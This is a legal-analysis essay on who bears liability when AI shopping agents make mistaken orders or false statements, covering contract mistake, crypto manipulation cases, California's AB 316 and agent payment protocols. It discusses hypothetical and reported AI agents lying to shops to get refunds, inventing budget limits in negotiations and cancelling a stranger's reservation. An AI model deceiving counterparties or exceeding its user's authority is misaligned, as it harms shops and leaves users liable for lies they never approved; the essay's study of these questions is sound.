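Shops often don't need the law of mistake, because under many online shops' terms a customer's order is only an offer to buy, which the shop accepts by sending the goods. If the shop notices the $6 price before it sends the lamp, it can decline the order and return the money. The shop can lose this protection if it carelessly writes in its confirmation email that it has "accepted" the order. The terms also give little protection for downloads, gift cards and other things that software delivers within seconds.

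Under section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that every US state except New York has adopted, two parties' programs can form a contract even if no human was aware of what they did or reviewed the terms. So neither the shop nor the user can escape a purchase just by saying that no person approved it. But section 14 does not specify when a mistake allows either of them to cancel.

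Section 10 lets an individual undo certain errors made when dealing with another party's program. If a customer mistakenly orders 100 lamps instead of 10, and the website gave her no chance to prevent or correct the error, she can cancel the order. She must tell the shop promptly, take reasonable steps to return the lamps, and not have benefited from them.

This gives little help to either side in an agent's purchase. The shop that typed $6 isn't an individual, so it must rely on the ordinary law of mistake. A user whose agent ordered 100 lamps may not be covered either, because the section refers to an error made by the individual. If the agent clicked through a summary page at checkout, the shop can also argue that it offered a chance to correct the order.

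American contract law can excuse a seller's mistake more readily than Singapore's. In *Donovan v RRL Corp* (2001), a newspaper mistakenly advertised a dealer's used Jaguar at $25,995 instead of $37,995. The Supreme Court of California let the dealer cancel the sale even though the buyer did not know about the error, because the dealer had acted in good faith and the court thought it would be unconscionable to enforce a price so far below the intended one. Under that approach, a shop may not need to show what the buyer or her agent knew.

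American regulations restrict airlines from raising a fare after a passenger has paid, which at first made it hard for them to cancel mistaken fares. In 2015 the Department of Transportation said it would not enforce this rule for genuine mistakes if the airline refunded the ticket and covered reasonable costs the passenger had incurred in reliance on the ticket, such as a non-refundable hotel booking.

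An agent can run up those costs quickly. If it buys a $50 ticket that should have cost $2,000 and books a non-refundable $400 hotel a few seconds later, the airline may have to pay $450 to cancel. The airline could argue that booking the hotel was unreasonable if the agent had already identified the fare as a probable mistake. A cautious agent would wait a few days before booking anything else.

### Mango Markets

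Unlike the buyers in those cases, who came across a wrong price, Avraham Eisenberg created one. Mango Markets was a trading platform that ran on a blockchain, a shared public record of transactions. Its users could deposit cryptocurrency and borrow against what they held. According to DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*, Eisenberg traded with himself in October 2022 to push up the price of the platform's own token. He then borrowed about $110 million of other users' cryptocurrency against his holdings.

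In a simplified example with invented numbers, a trader opens two accounts, and one sells the other a contract that tracks the price of 100 million tokens, starting at 4 cents each. He then buys tokens elsewhere until the price reaches 54 cents. The account that bought the contract now shows a gain of $50 million, and the platform lets him borrow against it. The other account shows an equal loss, which he never pays. Once he stops buying, the price falls and the gain disappears, but he already has the loan.

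The platform's software checked the token's price but not whether anyone could sell that many tokens at that price. One fix is to use an average price. If the price stayed at 54 cents for 20 minutes and at 4 cents for the rest of the day, the day's average would be about 4.7 cents. The trader could then borrow against a gain of only $700,000. A cap on loans against rarely traded tokens would also help.

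Eisenberg maintained that this was a legal trading strategy. In 2024 a New York jury convicted him of commodities fraud, commodities market manipulation and wire fraud, in what the U.S. Department of Justice called its first case of open-market manipulation involving cryptocurrency. But in May 2025 Judge Arun Subramanian threw out both commodities convictions and acquitted him of wire fraud, as Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader’s Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025) reported. The commodities convictions failed because prosecutors had brought the case in New York when Eisenberg had traded from Puerto Rico, so that part of the ruling doesn't make market manipulation legal.

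### Did he say anything false?

Wire fraud requires a false statement, but that statement can be implied. Prosecutors therefore argued that Eisenberg had represented that his collateral was valuable when he pressed a button marked "borrow". They also said he never intended to repay.

Subramanian found too little evidence for either theory. The platform had no terms of service, he wrote, and nothing at trial showed that using the "borrow" function created a duty to repay. The button could just as well have said "access collateral". The platform had measured the collateral's value automatically, so Eisenberg had made no false statement about it.

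The prosecutors appealed, and in a brief of 22 December 2025 they argued that the judge had ignored important evidence. They said that the word "borrow" ordinarily implies repayment, and that the platform's user guide required borrowers to pay interest and keep enough collateral until they repaid. The prosecutors also argued that a person can commit fraud without a written contract. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, does not appear to have ruled yet.

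The prosecutors seem to be right about the word "borrow", but that may not be enough to prove fraud. Someone who pawns a watch and never comes back for it hasn't cheated the pawnbroker, who can sell the watch, unless she knew it was a fake. So the case may depend mostly on whether Eisenberg misrepresented his collateral, and the judge's reasoning on that question is harder to answer.

It also differs from the reasoning in Renault's case. Renault's computer couldn't check whether a buyer was a pilot, so it relied on the information in the order. Mango's software measured the token's price instead of taking Eisenberg's word for it, and Eisenberg had changed that price. A customer who pushes up on a shop's scale while it weighs her fruit makes no statement either, though most people would call that cheating. Prosecutors have difficulty presenting such conduct as a statement. WilmerHale's *Reversals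 of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) explains that they have often tried to do so when the manipulation consists only of trades, and that three recent decisions show how hard it is.

The same distinction could matter for shops whose software sets prices automatically. Suppose a shop promises to match any competitor's price, and someone publishes a fake listing for the lamp at $10 to bring the shop's price down. The listing is a false statement, even though only a program reads it. But a customer who waits for the software to lower the price when demand is weak has said and done nothing wrong. An agent that repeatedly reserves and releases goods to influence the software falls between these cases. The shop could avoid the argument by ignoring unpaid reservations when setting prices and matching only established competitors.

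### Bots as victims

In another New York case, prosecutors accuse two brothers, Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, of taking about $25 million in 2023 from the operators of bots that traded on the Ethereum blockchain. In their joint motion to dismiss, which the law firm Steptoe has put online, the brothers stress that the bots were programmed for "sandwich trades".

In a sandwich trade, a bot detects that someone is about to place a large order that will raise a token's price. It buys the token just before that order and sells it just afterwards, so the other trader pays more and the bot keeps the difference. This works only if the bot's purchase, the trader's order and the bot's sale go through in that sequence.

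Ethereum records transactions in batches called blocks, and it selects a computer called a validator to add each one. According to ForkLog, the brothers acquired 16 validators. Prosecutors say that they placed orders as bait and waited until one of their validators was due to add a block. That validator then allegedly sent a false digital signature to the software keeping the block's contents secret, which made the software reveal them too early. The brothers could then reorder the transactions so that the bots bought the tokens, but the brothers sold theirs before the bots could sell. The bots were left with nearly worthless tokens.

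The jury could not agree, and Judge Jessica Clarke declared a mistrial on 7 November 2025. FindLaw reports that jurors apparently struggled to apply wire fraud and money laundering law to transactions on Ethereum, and that two of the three alleged victims had never been identified. DL News' *Court dispatch* reports that at a hearing in 2026, a lawyer for James Peraire-Bueno compared him with Eisenberg and argued that he too should be acquitted. Clarke said she would rule on the brothers' request before scheduling a new trial.

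The comparison only partly helps the brothers. Both cases involve a design flaw, but the alleged false signature is closer to an express false statement than pressing a "borrow" button is. Eisenberg's acquittal would help them more if the signature was simply an input that the software should have rejected. The bait orders are weaker evidence of a lie, because they were real orders and the bots' software determined their response.

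The bots were trying to profit at other traders' expense, but this is unlikely to be a complete defence, since a person can defraud someone who is behaving badly. It does affect what the bots' operators could reasonably expect, because an operator who relies on seeing other people's orders first has little basis for complaining that someone else found a way to see the bot's orders.

### Is everything the code permits allowed?

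Some cryptocurrency traders believe that "code is law", meaning that the program is the whole agreement. They argue that everyone can read the program before putting money in, that it applies the same rules to everyone, and that no judge can later add a rule its users did not accept. On this view, anyone the program pays is entitled to the money. A similar argument for a shopping agent would be that the price must have been acceptable because the checkout accepted the order.

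The argument has more force in a criminal case than in a contract dispute. People should be able to find out in advance what could send them to prison, and the Peraire-Bueno brothers argued that the charges against them were so new that they had no fair warning. Subramanian's ruling also somewhat supports the argument, because he gave weight to the absence of any Mango Markets terms forbidding what Eisenberg did.

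But the fact that a system's code allows an action doesn't mean its owner has agreed to it. The gym's server let an agent cancel a stranger's reservation, and nobody would say that the gym or the stranger had consented. In the brothers' trial, a prosecutor told the jury that there is no special law on blockchain fraud and no need for one, because the ordinary ban on lying for gain applies on a blockchain as it does on the telephone. The prosecutors in Eisenberg's case similarly compared Mango's software with the programs that banks use to approve loans. They pointed out that people controlled the platform and could change or pause it, which they did in response to his trades.

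A strict version of "code is law" would also let the operator step in whenever the system permits it. Quoine's system let it reverse B2C2's trades, so on that view B2C2 would have had no complaint. B2C2 won because the written terms said that filled orders were irreversible. The majority's rule doesn't make code decisive either, since a trader who programs an offer to exploit other people's mistakes can still lose the contract.

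Online shops are in a better position than Mango Markets was, because they nearly always have written terms. Those terms can let a shop cancel an order placed at an obviously mistaken price at any time before it sends the goods. The shop should include this in the terms that customers accept when they order, because Quoine had a similar sentence in a separate risk statement on its website and it didn't help.

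## California's AB 316 and the question of whose state of mind counts

The judges in *Quoine* could ask what the programmer had known, because B2C2's software did only what he had programmed it to do. The developer of a language-model agent knows nothing about any particular parcel, and the user may not know what the agent wrote to the shop. If the shop sues over a false refund claim, both may want to argue that the agent acted on its own. California's AB 316 has barred civil defendants from using that argument since 1 January 2026. But it doesn't help the shop prove that anyone knew the claim was false, which is usually the harder part of a fraud case.

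### What AB 316 forbids

AB 316 added *section 1714.46* to the California Civil Code. Under this section, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The section has no exception for consumers, so it covers a shopper whose agent complains to a shop as well as the company that trained the model. It defines AI as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs. A language-model agent fits this definition, but a script that submits the same form every time probably doesn't.

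Defendants keep every other affirmative defence and can still present evidence about causation, whether the harm was foreseeable, and how far someone else was to blame. An earlier version of the bill mentioned none of this. *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, records that TechNet, a technology trade group, and the California Chamber of Commerce feared courts would refuse to hear any evidence about the AI system. The committee replied that the bill only stopped defendants from saying that the AI had caused the harm on its own, and that plaintiffs would still have to prove every element of their case. According to a later analysis, the California Legislature's *AB 316*, amendments of 2 September 2025 clarified which defences and evidence remained. The final text names the three subjects the two groups had raised.

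The committee knew of no defendant who had won with the defence that the bill forbids. One of the bill's supporters, the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, wrote that the bill did not limit the plaintiff's burden of proof in any way.

To see what the statute leaves open, suppose an agent falsely tells a shop that a parcel never arrived, and the shop sues the agent's user for deceit. The user might respond in three ways.

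| What the user says | Effect of AB 316 |
|---|---|
| "The agent made it up by itself" | She may not use this as a defence |
| "I had no reason to expect it to lie" | She may argue this, because it concerns foreseeability |
| "I didn't know what it had written" | She is denying something that the shop has to prove |

The third answer, "I didn't know", is really a denial of part of the shop's case. In an ordinary deceit case, the shop must prove that she knew the statement was false or didn't care whether it was true, and barring one of her defences doesn't prove that. The shop's lawyer could argue that "I didn't know" is just another way of saying "the agent did it". The section doesn't settle this directly, since it preserves other affirmative defences but doesn't mention simple denials. But the committee wrote that defendants could still rebut the plaintiff's evidence, and the shop's reading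 would make people liable for lies they knew nothing about.

The statute doesn't help prosecutors either. Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, the bill's sponsor, described it as binding "civil defendants" in *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025).

If Andrew Bird's gym had been in California, the member who lost a waitlist place could have relied on AB 316 when suing Bird. He couldn't have defended himself by saying the agent acted on its own, but he could have argued that nobody would expect a question about a waitlist to lead to a cancellation.

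### Air Canada's chatbot

The committee found one attempt at the defence, in a Canadian refund case. In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares before he flew to his grandmother's funeral. The chatbot told him he could buy a full-fare ticket and apply for the discount afterwards. Another page on the airline's website contradicted this, and Air Canada refused to pay.

Moffatt took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions, and that Moffatt should have followed the chatbot's link to the correct policy. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers rejected both arguments and ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars in damages and fees. He wrote that it made no difference "whether the information comes from a static page or a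 chatbot".

Moffatt's claim against Air Canada was for negligent misrepresentation, which required him to show only that the airline owed him a duty of care and was careless about what it told him. He didn't have to show that anyone there knew the answer was wrong. Sookman (2024) explains in *Moffatt v Air Canada* that the decision was a modest step beyond earlier cases, which had concerned automated tools that followed a fixed program. Wong, in *Chatbots duty of care*, describes it as apparently the only authority directly on the point. The decision doesn't bind other courts, even in Canada, so it is more useful as an illustration than as a precedent.

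A German court has taken a similar view. *You can't blame the AI* (Heaton, 2026) reports that the Regional Court of Munich held Google liable on 9 June for AI summaries that falsely linked two publishers to scams. The court called the summaries "the defendant's own statements". Google had argued that users know AI makes mistakes and can check the sources.

Bonnie was a simulated customer to whom a shopkeeping agent promised $3.50. On the same reasoning, she would have a good claim against a real shop, because the shop would have let the agent speak for it. She could sue for the money without showing that someone never meant to pay, though a claim for deceit would require her to show that.

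A shopper is less obviously responsible for her agent's words. A business invites the public to rely on its chatbot, and Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms*, which discusses English law, suggests that a court would probably treat such a chatbot's statements as the business's own. However, someone who passes on AI output, labelled as such and without any knowledge of the subject, probably isn't responsible for its accuracy. An agent that logs in to the user's account and writes "My parcel never arrived" is closer to the chatbot, but a message such as "I am an automated assistant and I can't find a delivery record" would be closer to the labelled output.

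### One false claim, four versions

Suppose a shop delivers a $200 coffee machine, and the customer decides she doesn't want it. The shop would accept a return, but her agent uses her account to tell the shop that the machine never arrived, and the shop refunds her without checking the courier's record. The table shows how English and American law would probably treat her and the company that developed the agent, depending on what each knew.

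| What happened | Person | Criminal fraud | Civil deceit | Negligence | Restitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user ordered the lie | User | Guilty | Liable | The shop doesn't need it | Owes $200 |
| | Developer | Not guilty | Not liable | Unlikely | Owes nothing |
| The user asked only for her money back | User | Unlikely, unless she suspected a lie | Unlikely in England, arguable in California | Possible but weak | Owes $200 |
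| | Developer | Not guilty | Not liable | Possible if it should have expected the lie | Owes nothing |
| The user found out later and kept the refund | User | Not fraud, but perhaps theft | Arguable | Possible but weak | Owes $200 |
| | Developer | Not guilty | Not liable | Possible if it should have expected the lie | Owes nothing |
| The user asked only for her money back, and the developer knew the model tended to lie | User | Unlikely, unless she suspected a lie | Unlikely in England, arguable in California | Possible but weak | Owes $200 |
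| | Developer | Unlikely | Possible if it was reckless | The shop's best claim, if the developer owed it a duty | Owes nothing, unless it took a share |

The last column hardly changes because restitution requires people to return what they have no right to keep, whatever they knew when they received it. The shop paid because it wrongly believed that the machine was missing, and English courts have allowed recovery of mistaken payments since the 1840s, even when the payer was careless. The main exception protects someone who innocently spent the money in a way she otherwise wouldn't have, which is unlikely to help a customer who still has a coffee machine she can send back.

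State of mind therefore matters little for recovering the $200 refund. It does matter for punishment and for losses beyond the refund. If the shop spent $90 investigating the missing parcel, it can't recover that $90 through restitution, because the customer never received the money. State of mind also matters if the customer has disappeared and the shop wants to sue the developer.

### The user ordered the lie

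Criminal law has long dealt with people who use someone else to commit a crime. In an 1840 English case, a mother gave a nurse poison for her baby and said it was medicine. The nurse left it on the mantelpiece, and a five-year-old child gave it to the baby, who died. The mother was guilty of murder, as if she had given the poison herself. Lawyers call the child an innocent agent, meaning someone who carries out the criminal act without a guilty mind.

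This doctrine easily covers an AI agent, though a court may not need to rely on it. A customer who types a lie into a refund form commits fraud, and she also commits fraud if she tells a program to type it. American federal law also punishes anyone who wilfully causes another to do what would be a crime if she did it herself. The 1840 case suggests that the customer would still be guilty if the agent varied the plan, for instance by claiming that the machine had arrived broken.

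The developer is in a strong position. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) describes the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's July statement, which compares the developer of a misused AI product with a knife manufacturer. The manufacturer knows that criminals sometimes misuse knives, but a criminal's independent decision usually breaks the chain of causation. An AI developer could still be liable if its product was obviously dangerous and lacked suitable safeguards, or if it could and should have prevented the misuse. A general-purpose assistant would rarely meet that test, but a product advertised as a way to get refunds "no matter what" might meet it.

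### The user asked only for her money back

If the customer had sent a human assistant with the same request and the assistant had lied, she would probably have to compensate the shop. She authorized him to deal with the shop, and people are generally liable for false statements their agents make within that authority, even if they knew nothing about them. The shop would have to prove that the assistant knew he was lying, but not that the customer knew.

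Enyo Law reports the taskforce's view that nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI system under English law, because the system isn't a legal person and so can't commit a wrong that someone else could be liable for. An employer can be vicariously liable for a human employee who misuses AI, but not for the AI itself. English law therefore seems to protect the shop less against a customer who uses a program than against one who uses a human assistant.

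The shop could instead try to show that the customer herself had a guilty state of mind. In deceit, recklessness means making a statement without caring whether it is true. A customer who instructs her agent to "tell them whatever works" comes close to that, because she expects it to make some factual claim and doesn't mind if the claim is false. If she only wrote "Please get my money back", the shop would have a weaker argument, because an honest return would have satisfied her request.

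Wilful blindness covers people who avoid learning an inconvenient fact. In a 2011 patent case, the US Supreme Court required that the person believe there is a high probability that the fact exists and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. If the agent asks, "Shall I say it never arrived?" and the customer replies, "I don't want to know, just get the refund," she probably meets both conditions. Merely not reading the agent's messages is not enough to meet them. An English prosecutor has an easier task, because under the Fraud Act it is enough to know that a statement might be untrue.

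California's civil law is stricter than either of these. Under its Civil Code, deceit includes stating something untrue with "no reasonable ground for believing it to be true". A customer with the coffee machine in her kitchen has no reasonable ground for believing that it never arrived. So if a California court treated the agent's message as her own, the way Rivers attributed the chatbot's answer to Air Canada, the shop might win without proving that she knew about the lie. Her best reply is that deceit also requires her to have intended the shop to rely on the statement, and that she couldn't have intended this if she didn't know the message existed.

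### The user found out later

A customer who asked her AI agent only to get her money back may soon learn that it made a false claim to the shop. The shop's email might say, "We're sorry your coffee machine never arrived," and nobody has asked her to return the machine.

If she reads this before the shop pays and says nothing, she lets the shop act on a statement she now knows is false, which may itself be fraud. If she reads it only after the shop has paid, neither her silence nor her approval makes the lie her fraud, because a crime requires the act and the guilty mind at the same time.

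Keeping the money may be a separate crime. Under the English Theft Act, a person who receives property through someone else's mistake, and has to give it back, can steal it by dishonestly deciding to keep it. In the 1980s, the Court of Appeal held that it could be theft for a policewoman to dishonestly keep about £75 that her employer had overpaid her. Many American states follow the Model Penal Code, a set of model criminal laws whose equivalent offence is narrower. It covers property delivered by mistake about its nature, its amount or who should receive it. It may not apply here, because the shop paid the right amount to the right person and was mistaken only about the reason.

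In civil law, under the doctrine of ratification, someone who learns all the important facts and then accepts the benefit of an act done for her may be liable as if she had authorised it from the start. But American agency law ordinarily applies this only to acts by another person. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a summary by the American Law Institute that US courts often follow, comments that a computer program can't be an agent and is only its user's instrument. If that is right, there is no agent's act for her to ratify. The message was her own, but she didn't know it was false when the shop relied on it, so the shop can seek only restitution. If courts start treating AI systems as agents, keeping the refund could make her liable for deceit and for the $90 investigation.

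### The developer knew that the model tended to do this

Suppose the developer's own tests show that the agent lies in three out of every 100 refund requests. If the agent handles a million requests a year, the developer can expect 30,000 false claims, or $6 million if each is for $200. The developer knows that some claims will be false, but not which ones.

American tort law sometimes treats a person as intending a result that she knows is substantially certain to follow. Applied literally, this rule would mean that the developer intends all 30,000 lies, and that car manufacturers intend the deaths they know some of their cars will cause. For this reason, the American Law Institute's later restatement of tort law limits the rule to people who know they will harm a particular victim or someone in a small group, whereas the developer knows only that some shop will lose money.

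The shop could argue that the developer was reckless, but in deceit it would also have to show that the developer meant shops to believe the false claims. That intent is implausible if users pay a flat monthly fee, because the developer earns nothing extra from a lie. If the developer takes 10 per cent of every refund, however, it makes $600,000 a year from the false ones. Suppose it could prevent nine-tenths of them by spending $500,000 on a check that compares each claim with the delivery record. The check would save shops $5.4 million, but the developer would lose $540,000 in commission on top of the $500,000. A developer that saw these figures and decided against the check would have trouble denying that it wanted the money from false claims. It would also have received part of each refund, so the shop could ask for that back.

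On the same figures, a negligence claim is much easier to make, because a reasonable company would spend $500,000 to prevent $5.4 million of harm. According to Freshfields, the taskforce thinks it "highly likely" that a developer or deployer would be liable for harm from an AI system's autonomous acts unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. The developer's own test results would make it very hard to argue that they were. The taskforce considers the developer of a narrowly targeted application, such as a refund assistant, more exposed to liability than the developer of the underlying general-purpose model.

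The taskforce's phrase "highly likely" refers to causation. A shop would also have to show that the developer owed it a duty of care, and courts are reluctant to recognise such a duty when the loss is purely financial. In 2019 the Supreme Court of California refused to let local businesses recover income they had lost when a gas leak drove their customers away. A shop that has no contract with the developer may lose its case for the same reason, even if the developer was careless.

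AB 316 has a limited effect here. It stops the developer from pleading that the model acted autonomously, but the developer can still argue that it owed the shop no duty and that the shop should have checked the courier's record. If a jury put 40 per cent of the blame on the shop, a $200 award for negligence would fall to $120.

A rule based on what the developer actually knew also means that a company creates evidence against itself by testing its model carefully. A negligence standard mostly avoids this problem because it depends on what a reasonable developer would have known. Other people have now published tests in which models lied without being told to, so a developer that never tested its own model can't easily claim to be surprised.

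### Should the law treat an AI agent like an employee?

In *The Phantom Agent*, the law professor Daniel Gervais and John Nay propose using the law on human agents to close the legal gap between a human assistant and a program. They point out that courts, unable to see into anyone's mind, infer intention from conduct. Courts also attribute intention to companies, which have no minds. In one American case, a man who claimed to have sold his farm as a joke had to go through with the sale because the buyer could reasonably take him seriously. Gervais and Nay conclude that courts can treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose and hold the people behind it responsible.

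Gervais and Nay suggest five factors for deciding when to do this. The case is stronger if the system chose its own means, kept pursuing its goal when it met obstacles, was designed to make people rely on it, can't be explained afterwards, or operates in a high-risk field such as healthcare. The agent that invented the missing parcel meets the first factor, and would have met the second if it had tried another story after being refused. It doesn't meet the fifth, because coffee machines aren't a high-risk field. Gervais and Nay don't give the factors weights, so two judges could agree on which ones are met and still reach different results.

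Gervais and Nay also ran two experiments. In the first, an agent had to build a working server while the researchers introduced faults such as missing files and wrong permissions. In 50 trials it never switched to a different goal, even in trials where it gave up. In the second, pairs of agents negotiated 100 software licences. The agents consistently invented budget limits and cost constraints that weren't in their instructions. Gervais and Nay take this as evidence that misrepresentation is a predictable result of letting agents negotiate.

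The first experiment shows persistence, but an agent that keeps trying to repair a server may not be as willing to lie for a refund. The second is more relevant, but an agent given no budget and told to minimise cost can hardly haggle without making up a figure. A shop also has no reason to expect that kind of bluffing about whether a delivery took place.

Under their approach, the customer who asked only for her money back would be civilly liable for the agent's lie. She gave it a broad task, and they argue that people who delegate decisions should bear the risk of how the agent makes them. The taskforce would not hold her liable unless she was at least reckless.

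Gervais and Nay have the better argument when the user is a business. A company that files thousands of refund claims for its customers can test its agent, read its messages and notice when shops complain. Gervais and Nay justify their rule by saying that principals are "often better positioned" than the other side to understand the systems they use. This isn't true of a shopper who downloaded an app last week, and the shop probably knows more about refund agents than she does. It would be fairer to make her return the $200 and have the developer pay for the investigation.

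The analogy with employees has another weakness. An employer is liable for an employee's deceit because the employee knew he was lying, so a court applying this rule to a program has to decide what the program knew. In the coffee-machine case, the court could check the log. If the agent opened a tracking page that read "delivered" and then wrote "never arrived", most judges would be willing to call that knowledge for civil purposes. If it never opened the page, it may have been guessing.

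Gervais and Nay reject the more radical idea of making AI systems legal persons, which the European Parliament suggested in 2017 for the most sophisticated robots. Nobody can meaningfully fine or imprison a program, and Gervais and Nay want humans to remain responsible. Air Canada's argument shows the danger, since the "separate legal entity" it described would have had no money to pay Moffatt.

### Should a careless user be a criminal?

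An article on Mondaq, a website that republishes legal commentary, considers criminal liability using the example of a struggling hospital. The hospital tells an AI agent to bill the government, maximise receipts and obey the law. After several months, the agent infers that the hospital needs more money and starts using billing codes that inflate the payments. The US offence of health care fraud requires someone to act "knowingly and willfully", but no human at the hospital did so, and the staff were at worst negligent.

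Prosecuting the hospital itself is also difficult. A federal appeals court held in 2009 that a company's guilt depends on the wrongful intent of specific employees. Gervais and Nay are more optimistic, because other courts have combined what several employees knew. Suppose one employee at a refund company sees delivery records and another sees the agent's messages, and only their combined knowledge reveals that the agent is lying. Combining it might show that the company knew the facts, but not that anyone there meant to cheat. English civil law is stricter still. In *Armstrong v Strain* (1952), the Court of Appeal refused to combine the innocent states of mind of an owner and his agent into a dishonest one.

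The hospital may be less innocent than the article assumes. If receipts rise sharply and the managers don't ask why, a prosecutor could argue wilful blindness. That argument is stronger the longer the fraud lasts, and weak for a single $200 refund.

The article considers several remedies. Prosecutors could rely more on civil statutes, some of which double or triple the damages. Legislatures could also lower the required state of mind to negligence for some crimes, or drop the requirement. American food and drug law already does this for corporate officers, who can be guilty of a misdemeanour because they were responsible for the area where the violation happened.

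Lowering the state of mind required for refund fraud would be a mistake, because it would make the customer who wrote "Please get my money back" a criminal if a jury thought she should have checked the message. Officers of a drug company take on a responsible job and can hire people to supervise it, whereas she was trying to return a coffee machine. Gervais and Nay also prefer to keep criminal law as a last resort. They would use recklessness and wilful blindness against companies that release agents into high-risk fields without testing them. But wilful blindness would apply to fewer developers than they suggest, because it requires deliberately avoiding a test's result rather than just failing to run the test.

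Triple damages are more promising. Someone who keeps $200 when a false claim succeeds and loses a net $400 when it is exposed will lose money overall if more than one claim in three is exposed. A business that files thousands of claims leaves a pattern, so its claims could plausibly be exposed that often, though a single shopper's wouldn't be.

The law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, whom both articles cite, take a simpler approach. They would judge AI systems, and the people and companies that use them, by objective standards such as reasonable care, because the systems lack intentions.

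| Approach | The user who asked only for her money back | The developer who knew that the model tended to lie |
|---|---|---|
| UK Jurisdiction Taskforce | Not liable for deceit unless reckless | Probably liable in negligence, if it owed the shop a duty |
| Gervais and Nay | Liable in civil law for the agent's lie | Liable in civil law, and perhaps criminally reckless in a high-risk field |
| Ayres and Balkin | Liable if she used the agent carelessly | Liable if it released the agent without reasonable safeguards |
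| Crimes based on negligence, one of the remedies in the Mondaq article | Guilty if she should have checked | Guilty if it should have prevented the lie |

All of these approaches would hold the customer who ordered the lie responsible, so the choice between them matters only when no human planned the lie. Ayres and Balkin's approach seems best for deciding the developer's liability, because it doesn't depend on finding a guilty mind and it rewards a company for installing a delivery check. But a court or legislature would need to recognise that developers have a duty to avoid causing shops financial loss, which AB 316 doesn't do.

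### How much weight the English statement carries

Lavy, Munden and colleagues drafted the taskforce's statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, to cover harm that nobody caused deliberately. It therefore doesn't focus on customers who tell an agent to lie, and it doesn't deal with criminal law. The statement isn't binding, but Whittaker notes in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong* that courts have widely cited the taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and digital securities.

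Its main conclusion is that English law can handle AI without a new liability regime. That is probably right when a business's chatbot misleads a customer. It is less convincing when a customer's AI agent tells a shop a lie that nobody planned, because the taskforce accepts that without fault "the risk of harm lies where it falls". In this example, the risk falls on the shop whenever the customer can't be found.

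The Law Commission (2025) warned a year earlier that uncertainty about liability can make insurance hard to obtain, and that victims may then go without help. An insurer asked to cover a refund assistant would want to know whether a shop's claim is worth $200, $290 or nothing, and a lawyer couldn't currently say with much confidence.

### Asking the user directly

A shop can remove much of the doubt about what a customer knew by asking her before it pays a refund. It could text the phone number on the account: "You reported that your coffee machine never arrived. Is that right?" If she answers yes, she has made the false statement herself. If she answers no, the shop keeps its $200 and she can return the machine in the usual way. If she doesn't answer, the shop can check the courier's record before deciding.

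Email would be a poor choice, since many agents can read and answer their users' email. Developers could do the same earlier by having the agent ask "Did the parcel arrive?" and store the reply with the claim. A developer would then have a record of who supplied the false information, which would help in court now that it can't blame the agent.

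## Payment protocols for shopping agents and who bears a disputed charge

Technology and payment companies are building a record, called a mandate, of what a user authorised an agent to buy. Mandates should settle many disputes about whether a customer agreed to an order, but they don't show what happened to the goods afterwards. A developer that stores a user's answer to "Did the parcel arrive?" has some evidence about that user's refund claim.

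### From instruction to payment

Suppose a customer asks her agent for a black waterproof jacket costing no more than $160, and the agent finds one for $150. The agent and the shop need a common format for baskets, prices and orders. Google introduced one in January 2026, the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), which Handa and Gupta (2026), in *Under the Hood*, describe as an open standard that works with existing retail systems. Payment authorisation comes from a companion protocol, AP2. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* sets out who must check what, and UCP's *AP2 Mandates Extension* explains how a shop applies it. If the customer is there to approve the order, the purchase goes like this:

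1. The shop's server lists the items and the total, and signs the list. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check.
2. The agent's platform checks the shop's signature and shows the customer the order on a "trusted surface", a screen that no language model may control.
3. She approves it, and her phone's wallet or the platform signs two mandates for her. The checkout mandate goes to the shop and covers the goods. The payment mandate goes to the company that supplies her card details and covers the money. Both contain a digital fingerprint of the shop's signed list, so nobody can attach them to a different basket.
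4. That company checks the payment mandate and releases a payment credential, which the agent passes to the shop with the checkout mandate.
5. The shop confirms that the mandate matches the order it signed, its payment processor takes the $150, and both issue receipts.

If she won't be there, she can sign limits in advance, such as one black waterproof jacket for up to $160. The signed limits include a key that belongs to her agent. When the agent finds a jacket, it signs the final order with that key, and the shop and the payment companies compare the order with her limits. They must use ordinary software for this check, so the agent can't persuade them to approve an order outside her limits.

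The protection applies only if both the shop and the platform support it. Once they agree to use it, neither can go back to an ordinary checkout for that order. But an agent that fills in the shop's normal web form leaves no mandate. Mao and colleagues found no widely adopted implementation of AP2 in early 2026, so there has been little chance to see how mandates work in real disputes.

### What each signature proves

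| Signature | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The shop's, on the order | The shop offered these items at this price | Whether the price was a mistake |
| The customer's wallet's, on the order | Someone with her key approved these items and this total | Whether that person was the customer |
| The platform's, on her behalf | The platform reports that she approved | Whether she did |
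| The customer's, on advance limits | She accepted any order within them | Whether she would have chosen this jacket |
| The agent's, on the order | The agent she authorised chose it | Whether someone had manipulated the agent |
| The payment processor's, on the receipt | It accepted the payment | Whether the jacket arrived |

A wallet's signature is better evidence that the customer approved an order than a platform's signature is. The wallet signs with a key tied to a payment credential from her bank, so whoever approved the order probably had her phone. A platform signs with its own key, and the shop trusts that the platform asked her first. If she later denies approving the order, the shop will need the platform's records.

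UCP's rules give shops a little protection against discount-code abuse. An agent can send the shop hints about the buyer, but under UCP the shop should treat these as provisional and check eligibility at checkout against binding data. A shop that does this won't give a student discount just because an agent says its user is a student.

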